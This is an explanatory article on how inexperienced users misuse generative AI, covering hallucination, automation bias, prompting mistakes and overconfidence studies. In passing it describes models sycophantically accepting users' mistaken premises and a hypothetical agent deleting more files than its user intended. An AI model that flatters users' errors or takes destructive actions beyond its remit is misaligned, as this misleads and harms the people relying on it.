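# Misuse of Generative AI by Inexperienced Users: Skill Gaps, Overconfidence and Who Gets the Blame

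## What does it mean for an inexperienced user to misuse AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. People who have never written a program or studied law or medicine now use it to interpret their symptoms, draft court filings, build software and tidy the files on their computers. Some of them are harmed, or harm others, without anyone intending it. Misuse here means relying on a system where it is unreliable, or operating it wrongly. An inexperienced user is someone who lacks practice with AI tools, knowledge of the subject they are asking about, or general computing skill. Much of the research on AI use does not record which of these a person lacks, and a good deal of it does not separate beginners from other users.

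### What a generative model does with a prompt

A prompt is the text and any files that a user gives a model as an instruction. Chatbots run on language models, which process text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

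The model learns those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, developers fit it to an enormous body of existing text. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of answers, then makes it more likely to follow instructions. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that the resulting system predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. The later training also has a side effect called sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user.

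The same prompt can give different answers, mainly because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Developers can switch off the randomness so that the software always picks the most probable token, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces most of this remaining variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A server processes many people's requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting small numerical difference sometimes changes which token the software picks.

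Beginners have trouble learning to use AI by trial and error because the same prompt can produce a good answer one day and a different one the next. When a reworded prompt works better, the new wording may not be the reason.

A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted to not knowing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who asked only once would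 miss the conflict between the dates, which hints at an error.

Part of the explanation is statistical. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way, and the date may appear in the text only once. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a model with only pretraining will hallucinate at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

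Later training should remove such errors, but the way developers test models works against it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while a blank scores zero, so developers who select models for high scores also select for guessing. If a wrong answer instead lost *L* points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a three-point penalty. When Kalai and colleagues put factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under an equivalent rule, stated in the prompt, all four scored lower than they would have by leaving every question blank.

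These questions were about obscure facts, so the result has little bearing on everyday requests. But it does show why fluency is bad evidence of accuracy. A layperson can judge an answer's grammar and tone, which models almost always get right, but not the obscure details, where the errors are concentrated.

How often a user encounters hallucinations also depends heavily on the model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The best model, GPT-5-nano, treated 0.5% of the invented species as real, and the worst, a small Llama model, treated 92% as real. Both models are now more than a year old, but the gap between them matters more than the exact rates, because it shows that two people with the same habits can encounter very different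 numbers of hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or deleting files, as well as writing answers. A chatbot's mistake does damage only after a person acts on it, so the user has a chance to check the answer first. An agent may delete a folder before its user knows about it.

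### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The vocabulary for these failures is older than chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with automatic equipment, divided the subject into four:

- **Use** is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- **Misuse** is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions.
- **Disuse** is neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause.
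- **Abuse** is something designers and managers do. They automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with the result.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. The ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper's example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. With generative AI, a tenant who sends a landlord a chatbot's legal threats without reading them would be misusing it, while a tenant who struggles alone through a lease that a chatbot could have explained would be an example of disuse.

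Parasuraman and Riley observe that abuse, the last category on their list, can itself promote misuse and disuse. If a company presents a chatbot to customers as an authority on refunds and gives them no way to check its answers, the company is partly responsible for their overreliance. Under the 1997 scheme, then, misuse is not purely the user's fault. The scheme's definition of misuse is narrower than the one at the start of this section, which also includes operating the tool wrongly, such as by leaving a vital fact out of a prompt or giving an agent access to files it does not need.

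In AI policy, "misuse" often refers to deliberate harm. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers who use general-purpose AI in their operations. This malicious misuse differs from the case of the tenant with the unread letter, who wants a good letter. The attacker wants to cause harm and may be highly skilled, so neither better instructions nor a clearer screen would help.

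One common route into misuse is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to adopt an automated aid's advice without checking it independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, for instance by taking the wrong dose that a chatbot recommended. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to look for traps in a contract, gets a list of two and signs without reading the rest would miss a third trap that the chatbot had overlooked.

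Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or that the user should have checked. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance to include relying on an AI system without adequate verification, so a user can overrely on an answer that happens to be correct.

Automation bias affects experienced users as well as beginners. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey of research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, where most users are trained professionals. These users were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to think about. Unlike a cockpit display, a language model gives a fluent explanation with every answer, which makes its advice seem more credible whether or not it is right.

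### Three kinds of inexperience

Users can be inexperienced in different ways, and device regulators have long distinguished between them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers to study the people who will operate their products. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) separately lists a user's health literacy, general knowledge of similar devices, and experience with the particular device. For AI, the useful distinction is between inexperience with the tool, with the subject and with computing in general.

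A doctor who is new to chatbots might ask one which antibiotic suits a patient. The doctor would notice an absurd dose at once, but may not know that a chatbot can invent a journal article, complete with authors and page numbers. The doctor may also not think to mention the patient's poor kidney function, because a colleague would have asked about it. These are mistakes about the tool, and they come from treating it like a reference book or a fellow physician.

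A keen chatbot user with no medical knowledge makes a different kind of mistake. They write a long, careful prompt, ask for sources and open them, but they describe pressure in their chest as heartburn because they think that's what it is. The chatbot gives an accurate, well-sourced answer about heartburn, which is not the user's actual problem. The chatbot has not hallucinated, and the user could not have learned which detail mattered by practicing with prompts.

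*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes the same trap for people who go to court without a lawyer, who tend to describe their claims in everyday terms or through popular misconceptions about the law. The paper's main concern, and in its view probably the most likely outcome, is that a model will accept the mistaken premise and build its answer on it. This expectation is based on reasoning rather than measurement, though sycophancy would also make the outcome more likely.

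Lack of computing skill leads to a third kind of accident. For example, an accountant who uses chatbots every day might ask an agent to free up space on a laptop. The accountant gives it access to the whole disk, has no backup, and does not know that a program can delete files without sending them to the recycle bin. Experience in accounting and skill at writing prompts do not make up for this lack of knowledge.

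Most people are beginners in one of these respects and competent in another, so the claim that beginners do worse means little unless it specifies what they are beginners at. Knowing the subject does not guarantee safe use. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that court filings by prominent law firms still contained hallucinations as recently as April 2026. Those lawyers knew how to look up a case, so ignorance of the law does not explain the errors. They may have misunderstood the tool or run short of time.

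### From "user error" to "use error"

When something goes wrong while a person is using a computer, the traditional diagnosis is user error. Technical support staff call it PEBKAC ("problem exists between keyboard and chair") or an "ID-10T error", which reads as "idiot". Video-game players say "skill issue" to dismiss a complaint as the complainer's lack of ability. People who use these expressions blame the user before anyone has looked into the cause.

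The temptation to blame the user is easy to understand. *Don't Blame the User*, a chapter on testing medical devices, concedes that there can be no use error without a user. It adds that observers with an intellectual, emotional or financial stake in the device are even more inclined to blame the user. A chatbot's developers and enthusiasts have such a stake.

Medical-device specialists began to replace the term "user error" with "use error" in the 1990s. The change was gradual, and the FDA's 2000 guidance still had "user error" in a footnote. The number of incidents pushed regulators to make the change. Patterson and North (2006) report an FDA engineer's statement that more than a third of medical-device incidents involved use error, and that more than half of the recalls for design problems involved the user interface. A later review on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety,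 covered 1,573 device recalls between January 2006 and May 2008 and found human factors at issue in 810 of them, or 51.5%. If thousands of nurses and patients make errors with the same products, carelessness is unlikely to explain all of those errors.

Under the FDA's current definition, a use error is something the user did, or failed to do, that differed from what the manufacturer expected and led to a result the user did not expect. It must also have caused harm or been able to, and the result must not have been caused solely by device failure. The word "solely" allows for cases in which a badly designed device was part of the cause. The accountant's lost files would fit, because the loss came both from the accountant giving the agent too much access and from the agent deleting too much.

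The definition excludes deliberate wrongdoing. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), which publishes the main international standard on the usability of medical devices, calls this "abnormal use" and gives sabotage, reckless use and the deliberate disregard of safety information as examples. The IEC also notes that less skilled users, including patients, now operate medical devices. A similar change has happened with software since chatbots arrived.

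The concept is hard to apply to AI. An infusion pump has a fixed set of buttons and a manual, so its maker can state what it expects a user to do. A chatbot has an empty text box, so it is hard to say what its maker expected someone with a question about chest pain to do. It is also harder to tell what counts as abnormal use. A person who has seen the notice "AI can make mistakes" so many times that they no longer read it is disregarding safety information, but not really on purpose.

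Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, think it plausible that the device standards have reduced risks to patients. But they are concerned that the standards concentrate on the interface, for example on making an alarm audible, and neglect whether people then act as they should. Automation bias is one of the neglected problems, and a chatbot's plain and pleasant interface does nothing to prevent it.

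### Confidence and blame

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets 80 of them right is well calibrated. If only 60 are right, the person is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Attribution is a person's judgement of what or who caused an outcome. Self-serving bias is a pattern of attribution in which people credit themselves for success and blame something else for failure. Blaming a machine does not by itself show this bias, since a user who blames a chatbot for inventing a court case is at least partly right about the cause. Judging what caused a failure is also different from judging who is legally or morally responsible for it.

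A common account of AI mishaps is that beginners use AI in risky ways, overrate what they get from it, and blame the tool for their own mistakes when it goes wrong. Each of these three claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. To show that inexperience makes use riskier, researchers have to compare beginners with practised users, since ships' crews and law firms misuse automation too. To show that beginners overrate their results, researchers have to measure both confidence and accuracy on the same task. To show that beginners misplace blame, researchers have to establish independently what caused the failure, and ideally also ask the same person to explain a success.

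## What do beginners get wrong when they instruct a model?

To get useful work out of a model, a user has to settle on a goal, decide what to tell the model, read the reply, and revise the prompt if the reply is wrong. Researchers have found that beginners struggle at each step. Most of the evidence comes from experiments run before 2025 with models that are now obsolete. The failure rates are out of date, but some of the mistakes, such as leaving out a fact that only the user knows, would cause trouble with any model.

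### Forming a goal and putting it into words

In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) watched 16 people use GPT-4 for help with PowerPoint and Excel. The participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, though ten had used ChatGPT before. Their tasks included building an animated project timeline and analysing sales by income with a linear regression.

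Ten of the 16 participants began with a generic how-to question, such as how to animate in PowerPoint. One said it was easier to start with a vague question and refine it later. Another thought the model worked like a search engine. Vague queries make sense on Google because the searcher can pick the relevant result from a page of links, but a chatbot usually returns a single answer, which may not fit the task the user has in mind.

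Four participants pasted in the whole task description without working out what it asked for. Only two broke the task into parts and asked about one part at a time, first how to draw a shape and then how to animate it. Both got the help they wanted, but nobody finished a task. Participants completed 35% to 55% of the work on average, depending on the program and the version of the assistant. The researchers had chosen hard tasks and did not recruit a comparison group of AI experts, so these figures don't show how much of the difficulty came from inexperience.

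Beginners also bring habits from talking to people. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, asked ten people without AI expertise to improve a chatbot that guides a cook through a recipe, using only prompts. The participants tended to tell the chatbot what to do, as they would a person, and were reluctant to show it examples of good replies, even though examples often worked better with the models of the time. They also tried ideas as they came up, with little systematic testing, and drew general conclusions from a single conversation.

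### Deciding what the model must be told

Researchers call a prompt underspecified when it leaves out information the model needs to do what the user wants. The best evidence on underspecification comes from *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 120 students at three US institutions who had taken only one programming course. Each student got eight exercises at the level of that course, from a pool of 48.

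The screen showed the name of a function (a small piece of code that turns an input into an output) and a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. The student described in English what the function should do. Codex, an OpenAI model first released in 2021, wrote the code, and the website ran it on the samples. The students therefore did not have to set the goal or judge the code themselves. Even so, only 24% of their attempts produced working code, and they eventually solved 57% of the exercises. One student needed 32 attempts to solve one exercise.

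Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, analysed 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote in the same experiment. One exercise called for a function that totals a grocery bill. The sample list has six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 each. With 7% sales tax, the correct output is 15.44. One student's first prompt told the model to multiply each quantity by its price, add up the results, and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. That calculation gives 15.4401, so the code failed the test.

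The student added a sentence asking for the result to be cut to two decimal places, and the new code passed. Rewording the prompt to sound more expert, as in "Iterate over the list, compute the product of quantity and unit price, and apply the sales tax to the sum," would still have produced 15.4401, because it describes the same calculation.

For each exercise, experienced programming teachers listed the facts that a prompt needed to contain, such as the rounding rule. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained all of them and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. The claim in the paper's introduction that prompts with missing facts "almost always fail" is too strong for a 40% success rate. Some of those successes were lucky, however, because the function's name gave away the missing fact or the student had typed in the answers to the samples. The comparison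 is also somewhat circular, because the teachers based their lists partly on what successful prompts contained.

Many students explained their failures differently. In interviews, 46 of the 120 told Nguyen and colleagues that they thought the software picked out keywords, and they stressed the importance of using programming terms. Lucchetti and colleagues tested that idea by swapping terms in the students' prompts, for example replacing "integer" with "whole number", and having two Llama models write code from both versions. Across 65 substitutions, correcting a student's terminology never produced a reliable improvement. Some substitutions made the results worse, mostly where the new word meant something else to a programmer. Asking a function to "print" a result, for instance, is different from asking it to "return" one. Because the researchers changed only the words, their experiment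 is stronger evidence about vocabulary than the students' impressions.

Vocabulary may matter more when the user cannot describe the goal any other way. Eleven of the 16 participants in the PowerPoint and Excel study struggled because they did not know the software's terms for what they wanted. One tried words like "flip" and "move" for an animation and could not tell whether the problem was the prompt or the answer. "Move" does not specify which of PowerPoint's many movements the user wants, whereas a student who writes "whole number" has still said what is needed.

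### Reading the reply and revising the prompt

A user who cannot tell that a reply is wrong has no reason to revise the prompt. One study participant asked GPT-4 how to make a shape zigzag down a slide and back up. The reply mentioned a "zigzag" menu option that PowerPoint does not have, and the participant went looking for it. More than half the participants had similar trouble matching false instructions to the software. Several assumed the instructions were right and blamed their own unfamiliarity with the program.

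Khurana and colleagues also built an improved assistant that drew on the software's documentation and suggested better prompts. Experts rated its help with PowerPoint as 64% accurate on average, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. Participants got somewhat further with it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a real benefit. Only five participants used the suggested prompts, and about half of the group felt they already knew how to write prompts.

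The student programmers knew when their code was wrong because the website told them, but many still changed the wrong thing in their prompts. Lucchetti and colleagues traced each student's prompts and looked for cycles, in which an edit led back to a wrong result the student had already seen. Students who fell into a cycle eventually solved the exercise 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who did not. Hard exercises probably cause both cycles and failures, so the cycles may not account for the whole difference.

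About three quarters of the edits in cycles only reworded existing facts or changed their level of detail, and in most cycles a needed fact was still missing. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a cycle, 13 did so by adding a new fact, 20 by adding detail to an existing one, and only seven through a trivial change.

The model's behaviour made it harder for students to work out what to change in their prompts. Nguyen and colleagues found 107 cases in which a student resubmitted the same prompt, and in 86 of them the model wrote a substantively different function. Of the 120 students, 72 changed a prompt at least once and still got the same wrong code back.

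Because models' answers vary randomly, testing a prompt on one example, as the recipe-chatbot designers did, is also unreliable. Suppose one prompt works 60% of the time and another works 40% of the time. If a user tries each once, there is only a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that the better prompt succeeds and the worse one fails. There is a 48% chance that both give the same result and a 16% chance that the worse prompt looks better.

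### Do people get better with practice?

In the student experiment, Nguyen and colleagues reran the prompts many times on another model to estimate how often each would work. The average success rate was 17% for students who had programmed only in the one course and 24% for those with any other coding experience. Both groups were near-beginners, and the difference between them was in programming experience, so the comparison offers little evidence about the effect of practice with AI.

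In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up for its chatbot, Claude, at least six months earlier with those who had joined since. The data came from one week in February 2026, and Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher. Comparing users only within the same narrow type of task reduced the difference to about 3 points. With further controls for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country, it was about 4 points.

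The controls make it unlikely that experienced users simply bring easier tasks. They do not show that practice made anyone better, because people who find a tool useful are more likely to keep using it. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%. If the less successful half gives up within six months, the remaining users will average 80% while the latest newcomers average 70%, a gap of 10 points even though nobody has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and also that early adopters may have been different from the start.

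Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. In their early conversations, people who went on to use the chatbot heavily already wrote more complex messages than light users, brought more complex and professional tasks, and completed more of them. Individuals changed little after that. Their task completion rose by 0% to 2%, and the differences between light and heavy users were roughly ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

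These results suggest that much of the advantage in Anthropic's data could come from which users stay, though the two studies cover different products and years. The measure of completion is also weak. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini label each conversation, and when two people labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. Many conversations marked incomplete had no real task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". The researchers therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete a request was. They also counted people as new if they had not used Copilot in the previous three months, so some of these users may have learned their habits earlier on ChatGPT.

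Users seem to form habits of wording even faster. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users in 2023 and 2024. Regular users kept bringing new kinds of tasks, but typically settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five sessions. Those who wrote "please" in any of their first five sessions used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

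The users did not converge on a common style, so there is little sign that they were all discovering the same best way to write a prompt. But Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether the prompts worked, and the student experiment suggests that phrasing matters less than the facts a prompt includes. A person could open every request with the same words for a year and still learn to include more of the facts the model needs. The sessions also came from WildChat, a public collection that may not represent beginners well, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users mostly resemble heavy Copilot users. Together, the two log studies give good evidence that habits form early, but weaker evidence that people fail to become more successful.

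These habits can change. When users in the WildChat data moved from GPT-3.5 to the more capable GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again.

### Do better models shrink the gap?

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical formula for the quality of a result, *Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*), where *θ* is the model's capability, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort the user puts into the prompt. If each unit of effort has a cost *k*, a user who stops when more effort is no longer worth it gets a result of quality 1 − *k*/(*θs*).

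Suppose that *k* is 0.1 and the model's capability is 0.5. A user with a skill of 1 then gets a quality of 0.8, and a user with a skill of 0.5 gets 0.6. If the model's capability doubles to 1, the scores rise to 0.9 and 0.8, so the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The prediction depends on the formula's assumption that doubling capability has the same effect on quality as doubling skill.

In December 2023, the same researchers gave 1,893 online participants a target picture and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible with an image generator. Participants had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. Those with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. To find out why, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. Changing only the model in this way produced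 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model.

Participants at all skill levels adapted in this way, which is encouraging for beginners, but the conditions were unusually helpful. The target stayed on the screen beside each attempt, so a participant could see that, say, the sky was the wrong colour and mention it in the next prompt. A failed programming test shows that the code is wrong but not which fact is missing, and someone following false PowerPoint instructions may not realise they are false.

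A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 automatically rewrote their prompts, usually by adding detail. The rewriting erased 58% of the improvement over DALL-E 2. GPT-4 received the participant's words but not the target picture, so any detail it added was a guess. Prompt-rewriting software can make a request longer and more polished but, like the student who rewords the grocery prompt, it cannot supply a fact it does not have.

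More recent evidence does not settle whether the gap is shrinking. In February 2026, Anthropic measured an advantage for longer-standing users, so a difference remains with much stronger models, but there is no matching figure for earlier ones. Better models probably help most when the information a user leaves out is a matter of convention. A current model may well round a grocery bill to two decimal places unprompted, because bills usually look like that. But if the shop's prices already include tax and the user does not mention it, even a very capable model could add the tax twice.

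## Are beginners more overconfident than experienced users?

Overconfidence is dangerous because it can keep users who cannot tell whether an AI's answer is right from asking someone who can. In experiments, people often overestimate how well they have done with AI's help, but hardly anyone has directly tested whether beginners do this more than experienced users.

### Measuring overconfidence

The simplest measure of overconfidence is a person's estimated score minus their actual score. Suppose someone works through 20 logic problems alone, gets 10 right and thinks they got 12. They have overestimated by two points. With a chatbot's help, they get 13 right and think they got 17. The chatbot has improved their score but also increased their overestimate to four points.

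Suppose a person working alone scores 10 points on a test but estimates 12. If they score 13 with AI and estimate 15, they still overestimate by two points. To find out whether AI causes overconfidence, researchers therefore need a comparison group that works without it.

A person can also estimate their overall accuracy correctly and still not know which answers are wrong. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of 20 answers and gets 18 right is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell from their confidence which two to recheck. Researchers test for this by comparing people's confidence in their right answers with their confidence in their wrong ones.

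### Logic problems with ChatGPT

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, February 2026) used both measures. In the first experiment, 246 people in the US answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on every problem.

The researchers compared the ChatGPT users with 3,543 people who had answered the same problems without AI for a study published in 2021. That group averaged 9.5 correct answers, and the ChatGPT users averaged 13.0. ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.7, so the typical participant did not improve on its score. In the researchers' statistical model, the ChatGPT users' tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong as the earlier group's.

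The two groups took part years apart and could have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 452 people and its own comparison group. They also promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates, in case people in the first experiment had not bothered to think about theirs.

| Group | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
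| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment, people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by almost exactly as much as people without it. Their actual and estimated scores were both about 3.5 points higher. Only the weaker comparison, with the 2021 data, suggests that ChatGPT made people more overconfident. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports the four-point overestimate with ChatGPT but does not mention that the group without it overestimated by nearly the same amount.

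ChatGPT also made little difference to how well people could tell which of their answers were wrong. When one right and one wrong answer from the same participant were compared, the participant had been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Did the Dunning-Kruger effect disappear?

In the Dunning-Kruger effect, the people who do worst at a task overestimate themselves the most, while the best performers judge themselves more accurately or underestimate themselves. Some of this pattern can arise from arithmetic alone. If nobody has any idea how they did and everyone guesses 13 out of 20, a person who scored 8 overestimates by five and a person who scored 18 underestimates by five.

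Fernandes and colleagues modelled the pattern with two formulas. A person with skill *θ* gets an average share Φ(*θ*) of the problems right, where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion between 0 and 1. The person estimates that share as Φ((*θ* + *b*)/*σ*), where *b* is the group's general tendency to overestimate and *σ* reflects how poorly its members track their own skill. A *σ* above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate more than strong ones. When *σ* is 1, everyone overestimates their own skill by the same amount, *b*.

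For the first experiment, the researchers estimated that *b* was 0.45 and *σ* was 1.01 with ChatGPT, compared with 0.23 and 1.78 in the 2021 data. Without AI, the formula predicts that a weak performer who would get about 3.2 problems right (*θ* = −1) overestimates by 3.5 points, while a strong one who would get 16.8 (*θ* = 1) underestimates by 1.7. With ChatGPT, it predicts that both overestimate, the weak performer by 2.7 points and the strong one by 1.7.

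In the second experiment, *σ* was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without it, and the researchers could not distinguish 1.13 from 1. The claim that the Dunning-Kruger effect vanishes when people use AI is based on this result.

The raw scores look less dramatic. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points on average and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. The lowest scorers were therefore still the most overconfident, though in the model this results from the general bias rather than from poor self-knowledge. Fernandes and colleagues also caution that ChatGPT may have made everyone about equally skilled at the task without making them any more aware of how they were doing.

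People who do badly on logic problems are not necessarily new to AI, so the researchers used a questionnaire to learn about inexperience with the tool.

### What self-rated AI literacy can show

After the task, the ChatGPT users rated their own AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to check them. Those who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their task scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second.

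Aalto University's press release on the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, called this a "reversal" of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but in a reversal the best performers would overestimate themselves the most, and here they did so the least. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reported that the most experienced AI users had the most misplaced faith in their answers, but the questionnaire covered how well people understood AI, not how much they had used it.

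A correlation of 0.2 is small. It means that differences in self-rated understanding account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in overestimation. The questionnaire also covered critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Across the two experiments, only one of the four correlations between those ratings and overestimation was statistically significant.

Using one self-rating to explain another is also a problem, because both may reflect how generously people judge themselves. Of two people who know equally little about AI, one might claim a technical understanding of 6 out of 7 and guess that they got 18 answers right, while the other claims 3 and guesses 14. If both got 13 right, the one with higher "AI literacy" would be more overconfident without knowing any more about AI. The researchers gave the questionnaire only to the people who used ChatGPT, but they could have checked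 for this by giving it to the group without ChatGPT as well. If self-declared AI experts overestimated their unaided scores too, the cause would probably be a general habit of self-flattery.

In autumn 2025, Das, Thompson and Bego gave 212 new engineering students at the University of Louisville 11 multiple-choice questions about generative AI and asked them to rate their own skills (*Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, 2026). The test scores and self-ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). Students with more experience of AI rated themselves higher than the others (0.68 compared with 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but answered slightly fewer questions correctly (55% compared with 60%).

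This comes closer than the ChatGPT experiments to comparing beginners with experienced users, and it suggests that experienced users are more overconfident. I would not put much weight on it, though, because of problems with the test.

The five-point difference amounts to about half a question. The test's reliability, a measure of how consistently its questions test the same thing, was also low, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Low reliability can hide a real relationship, but the standard correction only raises the correlation from 0.07 to about 0.11. For one question, the answer scored as correct is that generative AI is unlikely to summarize the latest market trends accurately, because its training data may be out of date. By 2025 popular chatbots could search the web, so students who frequently used them had good reason to disagree.

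The "experienced" group was not very experienced either, since 59 of its 101 members said only that they had used AI intentionally more than a few times. Agreeing that you use AI skilfully is also not the same as predicting your test score, so the gap between students' self-ratings and their scores does not measure overconfidence the way the logic experiments did.

### When the AI is wrong

Overconfidence does the most harm when the AI's answer is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) deliberately created that situation with six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Across five experiments, 3,132 people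 were asked the questions and could always decline to answer.

In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time. Those who could click a button to see an answer the model had generated earlier, which was always wrong, declined only 3% of the time. Across the three later experiments, among people who had no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. That share would not have fallen if people had used the AI only when they had no idea of the answer, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

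One of the experiments also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, average confidence was 30 and 28% of answers were correct. With AI, average confidence was 76 and 10% of answers were correct. If the ratings are read as percentages, people without AI were overconfident by about 2 points on average, and people with AI by about 66.

The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering made sense only for someone more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI still declined to answer just 2% of the time and got 17% right. They lost an average of about 6 cents a question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI.

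When the researchers repeated the experiment with a reminder of the payment rule beside every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. The money also made people consult the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Showing the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines now do, led to much the same result as letting people ask for it.

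The advice was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues can rule out that people were sensibly deferring to a reliable source. But the design also makes people look more foolish than they may be in daily life, because someone who has learned that chatbots usually answer simple questions correctly would do badly in this experiment. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 often got the film questions right, except the one about Monica's vehicle. The researchers also did not compare beginners with experienced users, so the experiments show only how strongly wrong advice can affect people in general.

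### Eager novices and mistaken experts

Beginners might also run into more trouble because they are keener to use AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it. Across a comparison of 27 countries and six further studies, people who knew less were generally more willing to use AI. Undergraduates with lower scores, for example, were more open to using it for their assignments.

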